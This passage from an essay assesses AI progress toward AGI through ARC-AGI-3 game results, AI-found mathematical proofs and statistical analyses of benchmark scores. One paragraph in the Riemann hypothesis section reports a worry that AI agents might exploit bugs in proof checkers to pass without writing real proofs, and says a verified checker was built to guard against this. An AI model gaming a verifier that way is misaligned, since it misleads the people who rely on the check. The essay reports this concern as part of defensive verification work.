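Completing a level could reinforce a model's wrong theory of the game. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The next level required pushing and matching shapes, but Opus 4.7 built on its mistaken theory and never recovered. ARC Prize concludes that Opus 4.7 tended to commit to a wrong theory, whereas GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea without committing to anything. In one game based on mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 identified the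 mirror effect but kept bringing up Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

The harness may have caused some of GPT-5.5's indecision, since a model that loses its reasoning after every move has to decide again each time. It is a less convincing explanation for the failures of Opus 4.7, which held on to its theories for too long. ARC Prize used AI coding tools to compare the recordings with written solutions, then checked the findings by hand, so its categories are a reasonable guide to what went wrong but not a precise count of causes.

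Astra took much better notes. In a game with extendable coloured parts, it recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colour numbers. Another note listed the coordinates of the button for each operation. In a different game, it wrote its turn number, position, direction and whether it was carrying anything on a single line. Nobody had given it this shorthand. Such notes preserve the rules of a game in a form the model can use to plan its next moves. Opus 4.7 failed to do this with its correct observations in cd82. ARC Prize describes the notes as compact symbolic world models.

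With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that the best models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have understood a game. It had expected AI to keep needing more exploration than people even after it could win.

Astra's 99.9% run cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game if it played each one once. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Astra needed less experience with the games than people did, but its computation cost far more than their time. Its efficiency within the games is impressive by Chollet's definition. It is harder to establish how much knowledge Astra brought to them, because training on thousands of similar games would also reduce the number of moves it needed, and it could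 have had such training even though the test games were kept private.

### Why ARC Prize does not call this AGI

ARC Prize describes Astra as a step change in capability and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but not as AGI. It said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and a small set of actions, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result, whereas work and ordinary life are much less orderly. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, says that the games measure "a very specific part of AGI" and doubts that there will ever be a single test for the whole.

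Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* criticizes independent experts for repeatedly making the criteria for AGI harder to meet. It cites Gary Marcus, who helped write one definition of AGI and then shifted the debate to a list of ten harder requirements. ARC Prize could face similar criticism because it has replaced each version of its test as models have caught up. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027.

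The charge is only partly fair. In December 2024, Chollet said that AGI would have arrived when it became "simply impossible" to create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI. By that standard, researchers should keep making new tests, and a failed attempt to make one would count as evidence for AGI. ARC Prize also changed the scoring of ARC-AGI-3 in the models' favour by replacing the second-best human player with the median player as its baseline, although this raised scores by only about half a point. Chollet's standard has a weakness, since it doesn't specify how long people must search for such a task before concluding that none exists.

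Chollet's assessment of language models has shifted with the results. In an August 2024 talk, recorded as *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, he argued that they could not lead to AGI and that their apparent progress came from brittle fixes. A year later, in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) claimed more narrowly that large-scale pre-training "has plateaued on true generalization". By January 2026, he and his colleagues accepted that reasoning models had some ability to adapt to new tasks, but thought it depended on how well their training covered the subject. They still described machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce major innovations as science fiction.

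Chollet also expected ARC-AGI-3 to last longer than it did. In February 2026, according to a Hacker News discussion that includes intenex, he predicted that models would master it in about a year, with rapid gains if the big laboratories targeted it directly. Astra took about seven months. Chollet reviewed ARC Prize's report on Astra before publication, so its conclusion that Astra is real progress but falls short of AGI is the best available guide to his current position. That position differs considerably from his view in 2024, when he attributed such progress to superficial fixes. It is still consistent with his claim about pre-training, because Astra also had extensive post-training and could reason and take notes as it played.

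ARC-AGI-4 may be a bigger departure than the earlier versions were. According to Faisal, it will focus on the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas. The first three versions were persuasive because ordinary people could do tasks that the best models couldn't. If ordinary people also fail most of the new tasks, a low score would no longer show that a model lacks something people have, and the complaint about moving goalposts would be much harder to answer.

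## Open problems solved in mathematics

In 2023, Bubeck proposed an open research problem as a test because nobody knows the answer, whereas the designer of an ARC-AGI puzzle knows its solution. GPT-4 would have failed that test. During 2026, AI systems solved many open problems, including some of the most famous in mathematics. Like a case report in medicine, each success proves that one system did one thing under particular conditions. Its value as evidence of general ability depends on who chose the problem, what people contributed and how many other attempts failed.

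### From specialised systems to language models

In July 2024, two specialised Google DeepMind systems reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, by solving four of the six problems between them. AlphaGeometry 2 solved only geometry problems. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Neither system could have written an essay or answered a legal question. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the systems needed up to three days for some of them.

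A year later, language models at OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the contest's time limit. This matters for generality because the same kind of model also writes programs and drafts memos, yet it outperformed systems built for the task. Google had, however, trained its model on mathematical proofs and given it a collection of worked solutions. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt says that basically every leading model had reached gold level on the latest Olympiad.

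Olympiad problems have known answers, and Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) points out that solving them didn't necessarily mean AI would make important research advances. A clear advance came in May 2026, when OpenAI announced that a model had settled the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old question in geometry. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the proof came from a straightforward query to a chatbot and was the first by an AI that mathematics' top journal would probably have published if people had written it.

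### The exponent of matrix multiplication

A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying two matrices is one of the most common operations in computing. The product of two n-by-n matrices has n² entries, and the method taught in school needs n multiplications for each entry, or n³ in total. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021) reports that he had apparently set out to prove this impossible.

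The saving of one multiplication in eight grows with repetition. A matrix with 1,024 rows divides into four blocks, each block divides into four smaller ones, and so on for ten rounds. Making the same saving in every round cuts the total from 8¹⁰ multiplications to 7¹⁰, and lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. Mathematicians wanted to know the lowest exponent that any method can reach. The table ignores constant factors, which are very large for the most refined methods, so only its first two rows are realistic counts.

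| Method | Exponent | Multiplications for n = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| School method | 3 | 1,074 million |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 282 million |
| Best known in 2024 | 2.371 | 14 million |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 5.9 million |
| What many researchers expected to be possible | 2 | 1.0 million |

The exponent of matrix multiplication can't be below 2, because the product of two n × n matrices has n² entries. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that OpenAI released a proof on 2 October that an exponent of 9/4 is achievable, and a 111-page proof on 24 November that no method can achieve a lower one.

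The second proof is by contradiction. Suppose some algorithm beat 9/4. Someone could then use it to repeatedly reduce the resources needed by a certain kind of network, one that tests whether the words in a list are all different. Enough rounds would bring the resources needed below the minimum set by a separate theorem, so the algorithm can't exist.

Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* that an unnamed internal OpenAI model wrote the November paper. People supplied the foundations of the October proof, which relies on a theory of Strassen's, and examined the result afterwards. Rafael Pass found an independent proof of the October bound, and Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam extended it to every number system of the relevant kind. By 27 October, Shpilka (2026) had written an explanation for other specialists, *Exposition of OpenAI’s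 Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

OpenAI also formalised the final theorem in Lean. The formal version defines an algorithm as a sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications, counts each as one operation, and proves that the best exponent is exactly 9/4. It leaves out division, which the paper allows. However, Strassen showed in 1973 that division doesn't change the exponent over infinite number systems such as the real numbers.

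Faisal reports that the paper contained a second discovery, which two outside mathematicians noticed after publication. To prove its main theorem, the model had established a new kind of lower bound on the computational resources needed to check a list for duplicates, a question dating from the 1970s. If nobody at OpenAI had seen this, as Faisal says, then the model failed to point out an important result that a human author would almost certainly have highlighted.

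### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a formula estimates how many there are below any given point. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below one trillion, and the formula's estimate is too high by only 38,263. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann made a conjecture about the zeta function, which encodes the primes. He proposed that, apart from one simple family, all the inputs at which the function equals zero lie on a single line in the plane of complex numbers. If he was right, the error in the estimate for numbers up to x can't grow much faster than the square root of x, and at one trillion it can't exceed about 1.1 million.

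On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with an internal version of the company's model, Claude. By his account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began with an easier setting and steered the search towards one where he could perhaps combine two ideas, and Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. The proof is therefore better evidence of what an expert and a model can do together than of what the model can do alone.

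Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code, without a paper. The people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified it the next day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis and that dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement, and several proof checkers accepted every step. Sutherland also confirmed in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a proof that assumes its own conclusion.

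Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recounts that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026, and that some people worried an AI agent might exploit a bug to avoid writing a real proof. Breitner had never seen an agent try this unless asked to, but he still built a checker that is mathematically proven not to accept false theorems, and it accepted Alpöge's theorem.

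The result surprised specialists. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Terence Tao, a UCLA mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Mathematicians are still working through a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If that proof is correct, they can compare how a person and a machine proved the same theorem.

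### Released and unreleased models

When these two proofs appeared, customers could not use the models behind them. The same was true of OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The problem asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down in a finite time, for instance by reaching infinite speed at some point. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a proof that it can. AGI Society noted that a stronger internal model had found the proof and that GPT-6 Astra had only formalised it in Lean. Formalising a long argument takes considerable skill, but the announcement became famous because a model had found the proof.

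OpenAI's theorem is no longer the strongest on the subject. On the same day as the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released a proof that a flow can break down with no outside force acting on it. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that they used a computer to build an approximate solution and then proved that an exact one lies nearby. They relied heavily on AI but followed a plan that experts had expected to work. Tao (2026) pointed out at the time that their September results on related equations also extended a method from two human mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

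The best evidence about a model that people can now use comes from August, when an internal version of Astra solved ten open problems. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding the solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the prices of an earlier model. People then turned the arguments into manuscripts with Astra's help. OpenAI released Astra a few weeks later, so customers may get a laboratory's new capabilities soon after the laboratory does.

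### How many problems, and out of how many attempts

A list of successes doesn't show how common they are. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) warns that the number of new papers is a poor measure of progress and suggests counting solutions to problems on pre-existing lists. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months. That is more than in all of 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four.

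This method keeps AI companies from choosing the problems after they know the results. But it measures fame, which is only loosely related to difficulty. The total also includes problems that people solved with AI's help and leaves out failed attempts.

On 6 October, in its largest release of mathematical results, OpenAI published 372 from an unreleased model. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost all came from a single AI agent given a single prompt, so people had much less influence on them than Alpöge had on the Riemann proof. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the number of problems attempted at about 4,000. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 results as full solutions, which gives a success rate of roughly 6%. Most of the other results were special cases.

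Only 21% of the October results were counterexamples. djbinder found a similar share, a fifth, among AI solutions to the 300 most-mentioned problems, compared with a quarter among human solutions over the past decade. The AI results would be less impressive if most were counterexamples, because a computer can search for a single number that refutes a claim about all numbers, whereas a proof has to cover every case.

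### Why mathematics may be a favourable case

A model with a 6% success rate can be useful in mathematics, because a computer can do much of the work of separating good results from bad, which a person would have to do in most jobs. If a model had a 6% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, 50 attempts would give it a 95% chance of at least one proof, and Lean would identify it. Real attempts are less independent, since a model that lacks the necessary idea may fail in the same way every time. Lean's check can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning.

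Results without a complete Lean proof are less reliable. Only 42% of the October results had one. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the results and repaired 14 others. Maier reports that those three were unformalised algebraic geometry papers with a sign error. No comparable program can establish that a business plan is sound or a diagnosis is correct, so success in mathematics is weak evidence of how well the models do such work.

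A proof checker only rejects bad proofs and doesn't suggest good ones, and there are far too many possible arguments for a model to find a long proof by trying them blindly. Tao said in March that mathematicians valued the Riemann hypothesis partly because they were fairly sure a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) credits the October papers with "clever new ideas" that people could put to further use.

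In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes finding his favourite trick, which replaces a geometric object with a different kind of object from another branch of mathematics, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions deeply creative. The model had found new uses for his trick. Recognising that an old tool fits an unexpected problem is a large part of mathematical research, though a critic could call it recombination. It's harder to find a case in which a model has developed a whole new theory, but the Riemann proof could turn out to be one once people understand it.

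### Solving problems and understanding them

On 11 September 2026, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that language models can solve major open problems, but object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A famous solution used to be a sure sign of new insight, which mathematicians would then discuss and simplify until students could learn it from a textbook. The medallists fear that companies will produce answers too fast for this to happen, and without proper credit to earlier work. A week earlier, Tao (2026) had given the example of the Navier–Stokes problem. He argued that a solution would hardly change weather forecasting, so the problem's main value lay in the ideas people might develop while trying to solve it, and a mostly AI-generated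 answer could spoil it for that purpose.

*After Math*, by the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026), explains why a valid proof used to be good evidence of understanding. A proof can be logically valid, which a machine can check, and intelligible, which means people can see why the theorem is true. No person could write an enormous valid proof without grasping its main ideas, so validity and intelligibility went together. AI can produce proofs that are valid but not intelligible. This weakens the common inference from such proofs to general intelligence, since a proof that would demonstrate deep understanding in a person may not do so in a machine.

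Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that standards of understanding have always changed. The classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages that no one can fully absorb, and mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't digested. M. Levent Doğan, the other respondent, agrees that understanding is the goal but thinks the medallists should have criticised their own institutions, which have long rewarded people for the number of results they publish. He also asks why anyone should assume that AI will become excellent at proving theorems but stay poor at the rest of mathematics.

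The two proofs of autumn 2026 support different sides of this argument. Specialists explained, re-proved and extended OpenAI's 9/4 method within weeks, so it clearly contained an idea that people could use. A mathematician who has proved a theorem can normally explain the main idea to a colleague in an afternoon, but the Riemann proof is valid and so far unintelligible. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

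## Whether abilities rise together across models

A proof by a language model would be better evidence about its other abilities if models that are good at mathematics were usually good at everything else. Psychologists have studied the same question in people for more than a century and found that those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. They call the statistical dimension behind this pattern the general factor, or g. Language models' scores follow a similar pattern, more strongly than people's do. But a pattern across many models doesn't show whether any one model is about equally good at everything.

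### How researchers find a general factor

The table gives invented scores, in percent, for five models on four tests.

| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Law | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | 30 | 3 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 50 | 4 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 40 | 5 |
| D | 60 | 70 | 60 | 6 |
| E | 70 | 60 | 70 | 7 |

A correlation of 1 means that scores on two tests rise exactly in step, and 0 means that one is no help in predicting the other. Mathematics and law correlate at 0.9 here, and even the weakest pair, programming and law, correlates at 0.6. Factor analysis asks whether one hidden quantity could account for all these correlations. It first rescales the tests so that each has the same average and spread, then treats each result as

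rescaled score = loading × factor + remainder

The factor is a hidden quantity with one value for each model. A test's loading measures how closely its scores follow the factor, and the square of the loading is the share of the variation in scores across models that the factor accounts for. If a test has a loading of 0.8, the factor accounts for 64% of that variation. The other 36% comes from other sources, including luck and skills that only that test requires.

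Principal component analysis, a simpler relative of this method, finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variation as possible. For the invented scores, a single sum captures 88%, so D or E is the best guess for which model would do best on a new test. But E, the best model at visual puzzles, solves only 7% of them. This low score doesn't affect the analysis, because rescaling makes scores that run from 3 to 7 equivalent to scores that run from 30 to 70. A test on which every model scored zero would have no effect on the result, because there would be no variation to analyse.

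### The study of 591 models

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023, revised 2024), Ilić and Gignac looked for a general factor in scores from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They started with 3,862 models in March 2024 and removed those that seemed to be slight variants of others, which left 591. The 12 tests covered common sense, reading, school mathematics and subjects such as law and medicine.

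Every pair of tests correlated positively. The average correlation was 0.73 (0.45 to 0.50 for people), and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variation (40% to 50% for people). Part of the difference comes from the tests. Many had hundreds of questions, and models don't get tired, so chance affected their scores less. The tests were also fairly similar. Scores in European and American history correlated at 0.97, which is unsurprising because both were multiple-choice tests based on reading historical passages. None of the 12 tests measured spatial ability or memory span. Most of the models were small, with a median of about 7 billion weights, so the result may not hold for the largest ones.

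Ilić and Gignac left open whether the factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning skill acquired through training on similar material. They cited IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011. Its engineers had designed it for that game, and the psychologist Douglas Detterman argued that a fair test of its intelligence would use questions they had not prepared it for. Language models have a much wider range than Watson, but their training data covers much of the material in the 12 tests. Ilić and Gignac therefore called the factor "artificial general ability" and avoided the word "intelligence".

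Gignac and another colleague had also proposed using "artificial general intelligence" to mean the pattern of positive correlations, whatever the level of ability, which differs sharply from the term's usual meaning. Researchers have found general factors in dogs and deer, so finding one among language models is no evidence that any of them is close to human ability.

### Later studies and a second dimension

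The number of factors found depends on which models and tests researchers choose. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three, for reasoning, comprehension and text prediction. The tests in that study had an average correlation of 0.56, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks and found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variation. It concludes that many benchmarks measure much the same thing.

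*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that one component accounts for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. It also reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge. This apparent exception may be due to chance, because some correlations in the analysis come from as few as five models.

Epoch AI compared model rankings across a broader set of 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds, so a model's rank in one field predicts its rank in another field nearly as well as its rank on a similar test.

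Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis in which the main component captured about half the variation in scores. This component gave positive weight to every benchmark listed, from graduate-level science to programming. Models at one end of a much smaller component did better than their general level at operating computers and completing office tasks, but worse at visual tasks and very hard mathematics. This component was named "Claudiness" because the five models at that end were all versions of Claude; GPT-5 was at the other end. It was barely larger than expected from random data, though it matches Anthropic's emphasis on models that carry out tasks.

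### A single scale for models and benchmarks

If one dimension explains most differences between models, researchers can put all of them on one scale, even when they have taken different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, do this with the formula

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the capability of model m, and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. The logistic function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The slope α_b determines how quickly the predicted score rises with capability, and it's lower for a benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks.

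Ho and colleagues estimated a capability of 1.60 for GPT-4, 2.51 for Grok 4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. Suppose a hard benchmark has a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 5. GPT-5's predicted score is then σ(5 × (2.65 − 2.5)) = σ(0.75), or 68%. The table compares this invented benchmark with an easier one, also invented, that has the same slope.

| Model | Capability | Predicted score, difficulty 1.0 | Predicted score, difficulty 2.5 |
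|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 95% | 1% |
| Grok 4 | 2.51 | over 99.9% | 51% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | over 99.9% | 68% |

The easy benchmark can't distinguish Grok 4 from GPT-5, and the hard one would be of little use for comparing GPT-4 with even weaker models. If a model has taken both, its scores link the two benchmarks, so researchers can compare models that have no test in common. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers less than a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. They used a computer program to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fitted those scores.

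The formula fits well, accounting for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. It underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a programming benchmark and Gemini models on GeoBench, which includes images. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model, and say they used one for simplicity.

They also estimated that the best models were improving by 0.55 units a year. Grok 4 trailed GPT-5 by 0.14 units, or about three months of progress at that rate.

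Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. OpenAI's o3, which tied with Grok 4 in the estimates by Ho and colleagues, scores 147 on this index, and the smaller Grok-3 mini scores 140. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 154 in November 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 152 to 158. These models all predate GPT-6 and Grok 4.5. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason before answering.

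An index value means little until it is converted back into scores. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 mini, which has an index value of 142, scored 78% on a mock version of a difficult American school mathematics contest and 19% on a private set of FrontierMath problems. Under the index's model, a gap like this comes from the difficulty of the problems.

Epoch AI's index is more reliable for ranking models than for measuring how much more intelligent one is than another. Epoch says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but this depends heavily on the formula. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ and argues that the size of each step follows from modelling assumptions. An IQ gain from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same increase in ability as one from 115 to 130.

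### Why scores might rise together

Language models' scores on different tests could be correlated because newer models have usually had more computing power and better data than older ones, and their developers have worked on mathematics, programming and office tasks at the same time. Similarly, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children of different ages because both increase with age, even though growing taller doesn't teach a child any words.

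Epoch AI acknowledges this problem and points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. A fairer test would compare models released at about the same time with similar computing power. Ilić and Gignac could examine only one possible common cause, a model's number of weights, and found that it accounted for about a quarter of the variation in general ability. They didn't have enough information on the training data to examine its effect too.

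In its article on "Claudiness", Epoch AI describes two extreme explanations for why abilities rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all tasks, so a developer who improves it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers must work on each one, which they do because customers want them all. Both worlds could produce nearly the same benchmark scores, but they have very different implications for AGI, because in the contingent world a high score in mathematics is evidence only that the developer also had the money and motivation to train the model for other things.

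The truth is probably somewhere between the two views. Early language models learned many skills from ordinary web text that nobody had taught them separately, which is hard to explain on a purely contingent view. But developers now spend heavily on training environments for particular industries, which would be strange if improving one skill improved them all. Claude's separate dimension also fits the contingent view, though the evidence for it is weak. Grok 4.6's results fit that view too, since it scored slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on a benchmark of banking, consulting and legal work but much lower on the games of ARC-AGI-3.

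Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks that their developers could not have prepared them for, and checking whether the scores still follow the general dimension. This is hard to do because outsiders don't know what the models were trained on.

### A score across ten domains

Another approach is to compare each of a single model's abilities with a person's. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by the abilities of a well-educated adult, which they divide into ten domains worth up to 10 points each. The table converts their results to percentages of the full marks in each domain.

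| Domain | Examples | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, popular culture | 80% | 90% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a document, finding typos | 60% | 100% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 40% | 100% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Logic puzzles, planning a trip | 0% | 70% |
| Working memory | Reordering a list, following a film | 20% | 40% |
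| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, not inventing facts | 40% | 40% |
| Visual processing | Spotting oddities, rotating shapes mentally | 0% | 40% |
| Auditory processing | Recognising speech, keeping a rhythm | 0% | 60% |
| Speed | Reading quickly, reacting to a signal | 30% | 30% |
| **Average** | | **27%** | **57%** |

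GPT-5 gained 30 points over GPT-4, but a third of that came from seeing and hearing. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 zero for both because it could not process images or sound. The other large gains were in reasoning and mathematics.

GPT-4's zero for reasoning is surprising because Microsoft's researchers had praised that ability in 2023. The score includes a zero for reasoning about other people's beliefs, a skill that Bubeck had compared to an adult's. Hendrycks and colleagues award points in large steps, so a model may get a zero for an ability it shows on some problems but not reliably on similar ones.

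Hendrycks and colleagues chose the tasks and gave the domains equal weight, but accept that other weights would be reasonable. If memory storage counted for 20% and the other nine domains shared the remaining 80% equally, GPT-5's total would fall from 57% to about 51%.

In August 2026, the definition's official website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Later models would probably do better in some domains. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) attributed much of GPT-5's loss of points in reasoning to poor vision. Leading models had scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when given written descriptions of the puzzles instead of images. Khoja, who helped write the definition, expected ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps but thought that lasting memory would need a breakthrough. He estimated a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring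 above 95% by the end of 2028.

Memory storage is also the domain where it matters most what counts as part of the system. One example task is to recall an address that a user mentioned earlier in the day, and a system might do this if the software around the model saves notes between sessions. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that searching stored documents can't replace memory that is integrated with everything else a system knows. They're right that a saved note is not the same as a learned skill, but for simple recall, a user may not care where the information was stored.

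### Averages that hide gaps

An average of 57% could describe a system that is mediocre at everything or one that is excellent at some things and incapable of others. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that averaging lets strength in one domain make up for failure in another. If one system scores 50% in each of two domains and another scores 80% and 20%, both have an arithmetic mean of 50%. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the two scores multiplied together, is 50% for the first system but √(80 × 20) = 40% for the second.

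For ten scores, the geometric mean is the tenth root of their product. One of GPT-5's scores is zero, so its geometric mean is zero however high its other scores are. GPT-4's is also zero, so this measure can't show the progress between them.

Fourati's solution uses a whole family of averages:

M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

The s values are the domain scores, and p determines how much a high score can compensate for a low one. With p = 1 the formula is the arithmetic mean, and as p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. With p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which gives low scores even more weight. The coherence measure is the average of M_p over all values of p from −1 to 1. A system with the same score in every domain would get the same result at every p.

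Fourati replaces each score of zero with a millionth of full marks to avoid multiplying or dividing by zero. The starting scores come from a slightly different version of the definition's results, in which GPT-5's total was 58%.

| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
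| Coherence measure | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5's geometric mean is 16% only because a millionth replaces its score of zero, and the choice of replacement value has a large effect. With the ten scores in the earlier table, a floor of a millionth gives a geometric mean of about 15%, a billionth gives 8%, and a floor of 1% gives 39%. A floor of 1% would also raise the coherence measure from about 23% to 36%. No memory test is precise enough to distinguish a millionth of full marks from 1%, so the exact figure of 24% deserves little weight.

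Fourati also notes that the 24% coherence score is close to GPT-5's results on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which were 10% and 18% for two versions of the model. This is weak support, because the puzzles don't test lasting memory, the domain most responsible for the low score.

The criticism of averages is sound even if the replacement figure is not. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system with a total of 90% and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total. How much a summary score should drop for a gap depends on the work the system is meant to do. A model with no lasting memory can still translate a letter well, but it would be a poor replacement for an employee who has to learn how an office works over several months.

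### Whether a human test structure fits machines

The ten domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing people's scores on many tests. The theory groups abilities that tend to vary together in people, but abilities may group differently in language models. When Ilić and Gignac tried to fit four of the theory's groups to their 591 models, the calculation produced negative variances, which are impossible. They found only one narrower factor besides the general one, and it combined knowledge with reading. Those two abilities are hard to separate in people as well, and the study had no good test of abstract reasoning, so its failure to find the other groups is not conclusive.

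GPT-5's scores contrast more clearly with human abilities, because it got full marks in mathematics and zero for memory storage. A person who had never been able to form lasting memories could not have learned calculus, but training put the mathematics into GPT-5's weights before anyone used it. Fourati defends penalties for uneven abilities partly by citing evidence that a weak working memory limits people's reasoning. But a gap that would stunt a person's whole intellectual development can leave a model's existing skills intact, though it still prevents the model from adding to them through experience.

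The ten domains are still a sensible checklist for a definition that compares AI with an educated adult, but they are less useful for predicting one ability from another. A psychologist would expect someone who had mastered geometry and calculus to have at least some success at rotating shapes mentally or finding a way through a maze, but GPT-5 got no credit for either.

Adding people to a single scale of capability would create the same difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol solved most of the research problems in FrontierMath Tier 4 but did very badly on the ARC-AGI-3 games. People find the games far easier than the research problems, so no single ranking of the two tests by difficulty could be right for both people and the model.

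## Experiments on training and on what models represent

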